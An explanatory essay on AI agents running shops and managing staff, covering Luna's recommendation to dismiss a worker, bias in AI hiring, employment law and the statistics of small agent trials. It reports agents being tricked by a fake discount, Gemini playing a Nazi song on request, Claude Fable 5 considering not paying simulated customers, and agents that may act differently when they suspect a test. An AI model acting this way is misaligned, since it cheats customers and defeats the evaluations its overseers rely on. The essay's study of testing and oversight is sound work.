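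In most other ways Luna was very lenient. Andon Labs studied how Luna and Mona treated their staff and found that they approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. These figures come from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report in The Decoder. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter post on the same research, adds that seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the store closed. The agents also paid above market rates, and one offered to send an employee money through Venmo though it had no account.

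Leniency can get an employer into legal trouble. When an employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed. LobsterBlog says this broke California labour law, which entitles workers to one day's rest in seven. It may not have, because the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that workers may give up the day if they know they are entitled to it. Luna would have had to tell the employee about the right, and Andon Labs might have owed overtime for the seventh day. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

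The staff did not seem to feel oppressed. One employee, who had worked there part-time from the start, told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. In Stockholm, a barista told the Associated Press that managers had more reason than baristas to fear for their jobs. But people who choose to stay in an experimental shop with guaranteed pay probably mind an AI boss less than most, and reporters have not heard from the worker who lost their job.

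### The dismissal of August 2026

Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's workers, so they have a company to sue. It guarantees their pay, but not that they will keep their jobs.

Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before it hired the worker, according to TechFeed. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals. The worker had also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

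Andon Labs eventually told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the handbook but at first proposed only a warning. An Andon Labs staff member pointed out that the employee had already been through several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal, offering a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

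People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it. Luna recommended delivering the news in a conversation, so a person did that. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and he didn't think it was either. On August 14, Andon Labs said the dismissal was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee.

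Accounts disagree about how hard people pushed Luna to recommend dismissal. LobsterBlog, citing a report in Time magazine, says Luna recommended it only after a manager made clear that this was the desired outcome. In TechFeed's version, the staff member corrected a fact, which would be reasonable because a previous written warning changes a worker's position. Accounts also disagree about whether there were earlier warnings. The Next Web and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describe months of escalating warnings, which is hard to reconcile with 27 late arrivals and no warnings unless the two descriptions cover different periods.

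In either version, Luna did not start the process, and its first answer was milder than its final one. Software had played a part in dismissals before. In 2019, The Verge published documents in which Amazon described a system that tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations, though supervisors could override it. That system followed fixed rules, whereas Luna had to weigh lateness against other misconduct and propose alternatives, which is closer to what a manager does.

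A fixed rule would have helped Luna with the simpler part of the job. A program that compares arrival times with the rota could have alerted Luna, or a person, after the third late arrival. The worker would then have received an early warning and a chance to improve. Instead, the worker was told "no worries" for months, could reasonably have concluded that nobody minded, and was then dismissed.

### Would other models have decided differently?

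Andon Labs replayed the case on seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently, TechFeed reports. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In another test, the much older GPT-4o, which was known for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs.

Three runs per model is very few. A model that chose at random would recommend dismissal all three times in one case out of eight. But the chance that four or more of seven such models would do so is less than one in a hundred, so the models as a group did lean towards dismissal. The replays cannot show whether any model would have acted without being asked. If they included the prompts from Andon Labs' staff, they partly measured how readily a model follows a suggestion.

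The choice of model could therefore decide whether someone keeps a job. A company that changes its agent's model may also change its disciplinary policy without realizing it.

The models were even more lenient when hiring. Luna looked for a replacement and found an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes, which it interpreted as broad experience. All 21 replays across the models recommended hiring this person. After Andon Labs reminded the models what the dismissed worker had done, 18 of the 21 recommended checking references first. Luna could not reach any of the references but gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway. It then recommended hiring again, as did 17 of the 21 replays.

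A trial shift was a sensible idea and may reveal more about an applicant than a former boss would. But one shift doesn't show whether someone will arrive on time regularly, and several unreachable references are a warning sign. Andon Labs eventually required at least one confirmed reference. Luna could not get one, so the applicant was not hired.

Petersson does not expect the leniency to last. He warned that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

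### Larger studies of AI in hiring

Andon Market has hired only a handful of people, but Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then read or listened to the interviews, looked at test scores and decided whom to hire.

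AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. The last two figures are almost equal, so the additional employees stayed about as often as the others. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. About 5% of those assigned to it ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems.

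Transcripts suggest that the results were better because the AI drew out more information relevant to the job. It can cover every topic in every interview, while a tired recruiter may miss some. The experiment is good evidence for letting an AI conduct interviews for large numbers of similar jobs, but it did not test letting an AI choose whom to hire, because people made every hiring decision. Luna both interviewed candidates and chose among them, and the replays suggest that it was worse at choosing.

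AI systems that judge applicants can discriminate. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models match more than 500 résumés to job descriptions, and varied only the names on the résumés. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. They favoured women's names over men's in only 11%.

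*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the opposite bias in newer chat models. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12%. Simpler tests of the same models had shown little bias. An employer therefore cannot rely on an audit of a different model, or of the same model with different instructions.

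An employer can run its own audit cheaply by giving the agent the same application a thousand times with different names and counting the offers. This would be impossible with a human manager, who would soon recognise the application. The employer would need to use its real job advertisement and instructions.

Having a person make the final choice may not remove the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. This is a form of the automation bias that also affected radiologists.

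### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act does not forbid AI systems to hire or dismiss people, but it classes systems that select applicants, evaluate workers or decide on promotion and dismissal as high-risk. An employer that uses one must tell the workers and have it overseen by people with the training and authority to overrule it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027.

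Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly qualifies, and rejection for a job usually does. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can normally contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human step in.

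Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having somebody click "approve", but courts have looked at what the person really does. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to cut off drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company producing credit scores was itself making automated decisions if lenders relied heavily on the scores. By the same reasoning, an agent that ranks applicants might be making the decision if the manager always hires whoever comes top.

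Andon Labs would probably have passed this test if the shop had been in Europe, because its staff raised the matter, challenged Luna's first answer and reviewed the second. This human involvement makes the dismissal a poor example of an AI firing somebody, but it would also have made the dismissal easier to defend in court.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and entitles the worker to a written explanation. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers only people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders, so it does not protect Mona's baristas, who work for an ordinary café.

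### What US law requires

No general federal law in the United States requires a human to make employment decisions. Most private employers can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as their actual reason is not an illegal one, such as race, sex or age. The main legal risk of using an agent is therefore discrimination.

In Mobley v. Workday, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression says that more than a hundred employers rejected him after using Workday's screening software, once in the middle of the night and less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was acting as the employers' agent and was directly liable for discrimination. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The rulings mean that the supplier of an AI hiring agent may be liable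 alongside the employer, and that one biased product could lead to a claim by a very large number of people. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

State and city rules vary widely:

| Place | What employers must do | Does it cover dismissal? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Publish a yearly independent bias audit and notify applicants | No, only hiring and promotion |
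| Illinois, since January 2026 | Notify workers about the use of AI, and avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect | Yes |
| California civil rights rules, since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory automated systems and keep their records for four years | Yes |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out when automation replaces human decisions; small firms are exempt | Yes |

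None of these rules requires a human to decide on a dismissal. New York City's experience also suggests that notice and audit rules are easy to avoid. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits for only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The city's law lets employers judge whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply.

McGraw Hill's *California Legislature OK's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2025) reports that the state's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, to prevent employers from using software to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight. The vote was 28 to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. If the bill had become law, Andon Labs' review of Luna's recommendation would have been a legal duty instead of a company policy.

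Human managers have begun to ask chatbots whom to dismiss. In a 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers by the job site Resume Builder, more than a fifth of those who used AI to manage people said they often let it make the final decision. Gilman (2025), writing in Fortune, quotes a warning that companies risk making unfair decisions and losing employees' trust unless they provide proper training and clear guidelines on AI. A rule that applies only to the formal decision-maker would not cover these cases, because the company's records show that a human manager decided.

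### Does dismissal by a machine wrong the worker?

Some people think it does, even when a fair human manager would have made the same decision. Supporters of the California bill said that "bosses should have souls", which could mean several things, some easier to defend than others.

One objection to letting agents dismiss staff is that a worker who is late because a child is ill, for example, should be able to explain this to someone who can change the outcome. That is a reason to require a hearing before any dismissal, whether a person or an agent decides. An agent can listen to an explanation, and Luna accepted excuses more readily than most managers.

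Another argument is that only someone who could be in the worker's place should judge them. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that people who exercise certain kinds of judgement should themselves be open to being judged in the same way. A manager can lose a job and knows what it means to miss the rent, whereas Luna has neither a job nor a home to lose. The paper is mainly about courts, where the state punishes people. The argument is weaker for a shop, because a rich owner whom nobody can dismiss also fails the test, even if the owner can at least imagine needing the wages, and few people would say that every dismissal by such an owner wrongs the worker.

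A third is that somebody should take responsibility for the decision and face the person it hurts. Luna seems to have recognised part of this when it left the conversation to a human. Sending a person to deliver the news would be enough if they had examined the case and were willing to defend the decision as their own, but not if they merely repeated what the agent decided.

Huq (2020) is sceptical of a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* points out that human decisions are also often biased and hard to explain, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. A worker dismissed by a prejudiced manager gains little from knowing that the manager was human. This is a strong reply if agents decide more fairly, but nobody has yet shown that they do so for dismissals, and the replays, in which the outcome depended on the model,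 are not encouraging.

How people feel about decisions made by algorithms varies with the task. Lee (2018), in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, asked people to judge imagined decisions by managers and by algorithms. They thought the two were equally fair at assigning work and setting schedules, but that algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating people. If most workers would find it humiliating to be dismissed by an algorithm, that is a real harm an employer should take into account, even though people's discomfort does not prove that the decision wrongs anyone.

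An employer can respect the objection to dismissals without deciding whether it is right, because dismissals are rare. If a company with 200 employees dismisses ten a year, and a manager spends three hours reviewing each case at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $1,800 a year. That is worth paying even if the objection is only fairly likely to be right, and the reviews may also catch mistakes and discrimination. By contrast, having people interview 70,000 applicants for fifteen minutes each would take 17,500 hours and cost more than $1 million at the same rate. Most of the applicants in the field experiment who had a choice also preferred the AI.

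## What a small trial can and cannot show

Small trials are good at disproving claims that an agent never fails, because one failure is enough. A single offer of a Cybertruck for $1 refuted any claim that the agents of 2025 could price goods reliably. At the Stockholm café, a customer emailed Mona claiming to have a 99% discount and asked how to use it. Mona replied that the baristas could enter it at the till. Petersson told the AI Engineer World's Fair, a 2026 conference, that this exchange was part of the reason Andon Labs replaced Mona's model, Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

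Small trials also reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. One vending agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman, according to Andon Labs. Gemini, which ran a radio station for the company, played "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, at a listener's request. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it studied past sales and concluded that the hours were the best possible because the café sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. A designer could now add that mistake to a simulation.

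Such incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. If an agent makes one serious error in 50 orders, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,000 to one in ten.

### The rule of three

A trial with no serious errors also leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose an agent makes a serious error on each order with probability *p*, and the orders are independent of each other. The chance of *n* orders in a row without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible by the usual 95% standard, set this chance to 5%:

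(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent makes no errors in *n* decisions, the statistical rule of three suggests that its error rate is at most 3/*n*. An agent with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors.

| Orders without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors this allows in 10,000 orders |
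|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A café's 300 orders without a serious error could still be followed by 100 serious errors in the next 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trial alone cannot confirm that. If a serious error costs $50,000 and dropping human approval saves $5 per order, the saving is worthwhile only if such errors happen less than once in 10,000 orders. Confirming that would take 30,000 orders without a serious error, or nearly three years at 200 a week.

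If the agent makes one serious error during the trial, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. For 300 orders that is 1.6%.

The rule holds only if the orders are independent, and an agent's orders often aren't. If 300 orders consist of 30 different situations, each repeated ten times, and the agent always handles the same situation in the same way, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the limit is 10%.

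It also assumes that somebody would notice any error. If auditors catch only a fifth of serious errors, a clean record of 300 orders is consistent with an error rate as high as 5%. A company can estimate its auditors' catch rate by planting errors, then divide the limit by that rate.

A company can also mislead itself by repeating a trial until it gets the result it wants. An agent that makes a serious error on 1% of orders has about a 5% chance of completing 300 orders without one. If the company tests five such agents, or five versions of the same agent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will do so. The company should test any agent that succeeds again on new orders before relying on the result.

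### The case of driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report in which Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

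Even very safe cars will eventually be in a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and safer cars would take even longer. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

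More cars can collect the evidence faster. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) noted that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". The public therefore has to accept some of the risk before anyone can measure it.

Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles without a human driver (Dow, 2026, *Waymo says it has stopped 841 injuries in 271 million autonomous miles*). Waymo publishes its crash rates beside a human benchmark for each city, with 95% confidence intervals, and leaves out cities where it has driven too few miles. Across all locations, its cars had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the human benchmark.

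Waymo's record in Atlanta shows how slowly such evidence accumulates. Waymo estimated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars had driven there. An average driver would have about a 30% chance of having none over that distance, so a record with no serious crashes would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer. Crashes with any injury are more common, and the company could already report a statistically significant 86% reduction in those.

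A company testing a purchasing agent can learn about small mistakes, such as wrong quantities and late orders, long before it learns about serious ones. But an agent that always orders the right quantity might still pay a forged invoice, so a low rate of small mistakes is only weak evidence that serious ones are rare.

Outsiders have also checked Waymo's record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. By contrast, most figures on agent-run shops come from Andon Labs and Anthropic, which run the trials. Even Waymo's record covers only the conditions its cars drive in, which Quartz (2026) describes as urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

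### Was Astra really ahead of Fable?

Make Me a Million-Bench, the trial of fifteen online companies, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 because Astra's companies lost less money on average. Andon Labs published each company's losses, so we can check whether chance could explain the difference.

Fable's companies lost $95, $104, $134, $177 and $503, an average of $202.60. Astra's lost $18, $30, $64, $81 and $254, an average of $89.40, which is about $113 less than Fable's.

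The next step is to measure how much each model's results vary. The standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the average, is $171.0 for Fable and $95.4 for Astra. With five companies each, the standard error of the gap is

√(171.0²/5 + 95.4²/5) ≈ $88.

The gap is 1.3 times its standard error. With so few companies, it would have to be about 2.4 times to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

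Another way to check is to pool the ten losses and divide them into two groups of five in every possible way. There are 252 ways, and 64 of them produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If the choice of model made no difference, a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time.

Fable's average also depends heavily on one company, the seller of funeral programmes that lost $503. Without it the gap would shrink to $38. The company still belongs in the average, because overspending on advertising is the kind of mistake such a trial should measure.

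The trial provides fairly good evidence that Astra lost less than Gemini 4 Neon. Their average losses differ by $167, and only four of the 252 possible ways to divide their results into two groups produce a gap that large. But Astra may have lost less because it spent little rather than because it ran its companies well.

If the true gap between Fable and Astra is $113 and their results vary as much as they did here, a trial would need about 24 companies per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the same average losses, those 48 companies would lose about $7,000 in total, not counting the cost of running the models.

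Simulations are easier to repeat, but even their rankings can be uncertain. In the Vending-Bench 2 results of September 2026, Andon Labs placed Claude Opus 5 $245 ahead of the older Opus 4.7, but the margin of error on Opus 5's score alone was $2,094. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

Such a calculation is impossible with a single shop, because one shop can't show how much results would vary between shops with the same agent. Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem". Andon Labs also gave several models a radio station each, and Claude's station ended up with about 60% of the listeners. Petersson could not tell whether they preferred Claude's music or the way it talked to its audience.

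### Unusual customers

The customers in a trial may not behave like a company's usual ones. Most of Andon Labs' vending machines stood in the offices of AI companies, where people tried to trick the agents several times on a typical day. Andon Labs accepted that this might "sacrifice some realism", but thought it worthwhile for finding weaknesses. The effect on profits is hard to predict. Colleagues order more tungsten cubes than strangers would, and one of them stopped the illegal onion contract, but they also demand more discounts.

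A company could fix this by separating the two purposes. It could measure profits at a shop whose customers have no connection to the project, and pay testers to attack a copy of the agent elsewhere.

Novelty also distorts sales. Under Gemini, the Stockholm café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in about $9,000, losing roughly $6,000 before fixed costs. Its results improved modestly under GPT-5.5, but Petersson warned that this was not a fair comparison of the two models, because newspapers were writing about the café while Gemini managed it and business was quieter when GPT-5.5 took over.

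Andon Labs could have waited for the publicity to fade and then tossed a coin every few weeks to decide which model ran the café. Over enough periods, both models would get their share of holidays and rainy weeks. The first few days of each period should not count, because one model would still be selling stock the other had bought.

Larger sums attract customers with more to gain from fraud. Anthropic reports that even in the office shop, some of its staff tried to buy gold bars below market value. An agent that has safely handled a thousand $20 orders has dealt with hardly anyone who had a reason to plan a careful fraud. The comparison with cars also fails here, because a fraudster may wait until a company trusts its agent with large payments, whereas pedestrians do not step into the road more often because a car has a good safety record.

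The company can test whether people can defraud the agent before raising the limit. It could offer $500 to anyone who gets the agent to approve a fake invoice for $20,000, while the payment software blocks the payment. Failed attacks would not prove that the agent is safe, because a real fraudster might try harder for $20,000 than a tester does for $500.

### Unrecorded help and changes during the trial

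Some of an agent's success may be due to the people around it. Anthropic says people gave the agents running the office vending machine a good deal of support, from stacking shelves to rescuing them from bad deals, although Fortune describes the machine as a business that an AI ran "entirely on its own, with no human input". To know what the agent achieved, a company has to record every intervention, including who started it and how long it took, and subtract the cost of that time from the profit.

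Mistakes that a person stopped should also count as the agent's mistakes. The $5 MacBooks, for example, cost Andon Labs nothing, but that deal is one of the most important results of the trial if the question is whether the agent can operate without approval.

Changing several things at once, as Anthropic did in Project Vend's second phase, makes it hard to learn which of them worked. But a company with eight shops could test three changes together, such as a new model, a stock database and a pricing checklist, by giving each shop a different one of the eight possible combinations. Each change would then be present in four shops and absent in four, so the company could compare the two groups. With only eight shops, differences in location could still hide a small improvement, so it would help to run the same combinations many times in a simulation first.

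Results from one model are also weaker evidence about the model that replaces it. Between March 4 and June 22, 2026, Andon Market ran on three versions of Claude and made 512 sales. If one model had handled all 512 without a serious error, its highest plausible error rate would be about 0.6%. If each of the three had handled a third of the sales, also without a serious error, the highest plausible rate for each would be about 1.8%.

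The new model may also be worse. When Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs at first suspected a fault in its benchmark. According to Petersson, Anthropic had disclosed that it removed training meant to develop the model's business skills. A company can save difficult cases from its records and run each new model on them before switching. It can also let the new model make recommendations for a few weeks while the old one keeps placing orders.

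### Mistakes that the score misses

Some failures, such as Neon's false birth dates, may cause trouble only after the trial ends. An agent's behaviour can also get worse over time. Andon Labs found that its agents' language seemed to become more grandiose as they wrote to themselves and each other. Once, when staff were slow to handle refunds, a chief executive agent wrote about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many meaningless notes and tasks.

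A simulated year can reveal some delayed problems within days, but in a real trial the company has to wait for them. If problems with a supplier usually take six months to appear, only orders more than six months old should count towards *n* in the rule of three, because newer orders may still go wrong. When the trial ends, the company should also list every contract, promised refund and unsold item that the agent leaves behind, and include their likely cost in the result.

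An agent may score well by doing nothing, as Astra did. Charging each company rent would not fix the ranking, because an idle company and a busy one would pay the same. A longer trial would help, because advertising and experiments would have time to produce returns. In purchasing, the company can count orders the agent should have placed but didn't. If an agent lets a café run out of milk, the mistake won't appear in its records as a bad purchase.

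Tests of whether an agent can resist tricks have the same weakness, because an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. After GPT-5.5 took over the Stockholm café, an influencer who claimed to have 17,000 followers offered to promote it in return for something free. GPT-5.5 refused, though Petersson thought the offer might have been a good investment. A fair test would mix fraudulent requests with reasonable ones and penalise the agent for mistakes on either.

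### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks nobody real is involved. In one simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered not paying for a faulty item because, it wrote, "customers are part of the simulation anyway". This does not show that it would cheat a real customer, but good behaviour in a simulation would not show that it would be honest with one either, since it might have suspected that someone was checking.

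A real shop avoids much of this problem but cannot repeat the same situation many times. Petersson presented a method in which Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues from there in a simulation. It can give the same request to as many copies as it likes.

Andon Labs first used this method to study the radio incident. It gave four models the request for "Erika" 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. Some of Gemini's written reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but Gemini then played it anyway. A company should therefore judge an agent by what it does rather than by the concerns in its written reasoning.

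If there are no failures in 25 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, by the rule of three. This limit applies only to that request at that moment, however many copies Andon Labs makes, because a different song or a more persuasive listener could get a different answer.

Petersson says the agents in these copies seem less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few steps. Their suspicion might grow as the simulated customers begin to differ from real ones. When he asked the agent in a copy of Andon Market whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it ran a real store. That is encouraging, but an agent that suspected a test might have given the same answer.

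A company can make tests harder to recognise by hiding them among real work. It might send its purchasing agent one fake invoice for every few hundred real ones, in the usual format and from a plausible supplier, and have software ready to stop the payment. Even an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test would then have to treat every invoice carefully.

### Control shops run by people

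None of these remedies shows whether a person would have done better. To find that out, a company needs control shops, where people do the same job under the same conditions. Andon Market's balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612 between March 4 and June 22. On its chart of the balance, Andon Labs attributes one of the larger drops to rent, so at least some of the rent comes out of Luna's budget. A human manager of a control shop would have paid rent too, so comparing the two shops would show how much of the fall was due to Luna's decisions.

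The company should choose at random which shops get an agent, because otherwise it may give the agent the easiest ones. The managers of the other shops should have the same budget and software as the agent, and the company should record the help that both receive. People in those shops may also work harder than usual because they know they are in a trial, which would make the agent look worse than it is.

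Such a trial can need surprisingly many shops. Suppose monthly profits have a standard deviation of $2,000 between shops. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $1,000 a month, the company would need about 63 shops in each group. It could use far fewer by matching similar shops in pairs and giving an agent to one shop in each pair. If the difference in profit within pairs has a standard deviation of $1,000, about ten pairs would be enough.

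A few more shops could use reordering software with fixed rules. If those shops earned as much as the agent's shops, the company would have little reason to use an agent. In others, a manager could approve the agent's decisions, which would show whether approval improves the results enough to cover the cost of the manager's time.

Even a well-designed comparison provides little evidence about rare large losses. If an agent runs ten shops for six months without a major fraud, the company has the equivalent of five years' experience from one shop. By the rule of three, that record is still compatible with an average of one major fraud per shop every 20 months. A company that cannot afford such a loss has to cap the agent's commitments in advance.

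## How good an agent should be before it gets more authority

A cap keeps the worst loss affordable, but a company still has to decide how well an agent must perform before people stop approving its decisions. It could judge the agent by its profit, whether it does as well as a competent person, how often it makes serious errors, or the most it could lose.

A company needs to know whether its agent makes money, but profit alone is a poor reason to give it more authority. Vending-Bench 2 scores agents only by their final bank balance, and Andon Labs tells them that unrealised profits do not count. An agent that ends the year with $2,000 of unsold drinks therefore scores worse than one that lets the machine run empty in the last weeks, although an owner would rather take over the full machine. Scoring by profit also rewards luck and successful lies to suppliers.

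Epoch AI grades models on its own regular work, using the criteria it would apply to an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) consider a task fit to automate only when a model scores 100%. Anthropic set a lower standard for an AI shop manager, asking only that it compete with people at a lower cost in some cases. That seems more sensible for a shop. If an agent loses $3,000 a year more than the manager through bad orders but saves $10,000 of the manager's time, the owner is $7,000 better off with the agent. This comparison fails when the agent's worst losses are too rare to appear in the accounts. It also depends on knowing how well people do these jobs, which hardly anyone has measured.

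The idea of setting a maximum rate of serious errors comes from safety engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot into real use, and stricter ones if nobody checks its output. Its overall reliability score excludes safety, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

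The US aviation regulator has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could confirm that rate by flying, since by the rule of three it would take about three billion hours without such an error. Aviation and nuclear engineers instead work out how each part could fail and how likely that is. A language model has no comparable list of parts, so a company depends much more on trials. An acceptable error rate also depends on volume. If one order in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, a shop that places 20 orders a week has about one such error a year, while a supermarket chain that places 50,000 a week has about 50 every week.

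Safety engineers also require a limit on the harm a failure can cause. For a shop, that means a maximum possible loss across everything the agent can commit the shop to. The shop can meet this standard before any trial, because payment software enforces a spending limit however good the agent is. But an agent with a limit of $5,000 a month can still waste $5,000 every month, and a limit on a payment card does not prevent an unfair dismissal.

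The company should therefore first set the limit according to how much it can afford to lose. It should then use the agent's error rate to decide whether people need to approve decisions within that limit. To decide whether the agent is worth using at all, the company should compare the agent's profit with what a person would have made.

### When prior approval pays

Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong decision, *q* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and *c* the cost of a review. Without review, the company expects to lose *pL* per decision. With review, it loses (1 − *q*)*pL* to the mistakes that get through and pays *c*. Review is cheaper if

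*qpL* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, and the average error costs $500. If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong, a review saves $6 on average, so it is worth paying for. If the agent improves and gets only 1% wrong, a review saves $3 and the company loses $2 on each one. Reviews break even at an error rate of one in 60, or about 1.7%.

The assumed 60% is probably generous. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate reviewing the 2% agent would save only $1.36 per order. Reviewers will probably also catch a smaller share of bad orders as the agent improves and those orders become rarer. Reviewers turn down good orders too, and if the manager wrongly blocks 3% of them, each of which would have earned $50, that costs $1.47 per order, more than the $1 gained by reviewing the 2% agent.

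If the improved agent also has a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million on each order, the expected loss per order rises by $10. Reviewers who catch 60% of these errors too would save $6 of that. Each review would then be worth $9, and requiring approval would again be worth the cost. It would break even if reviewers caught only a fifth of the very large errors.

A trial cannot realistically show whether that chance exists. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 orders without such a loss, or 29 years at 200 orders a week. To justify dropping approval, the company would need about 900,000 orders without such a loss, because in this example a review pays for itself at any rate above one in 300,000.

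Companies need spending limits to contain the losses that trials cannot measure. A limit also makes the exact chance of a rare failure much less important. If software blocks every commitment above $2,000, such a failure costs at most $2,000, and a one-in-100,000 chance of it adds two cents to the expected loss per order. If the true chance is ten times higher, it adds 20 cents. Either way, reviewing an ordinary order is worth little more than $3, which is less than the $5 it costs, so the company can stop paying for it. If 2% of orders exceed the limit and go to the manager, reviews cost an average of ten cents per order, compared with $5 for reviewing everything.

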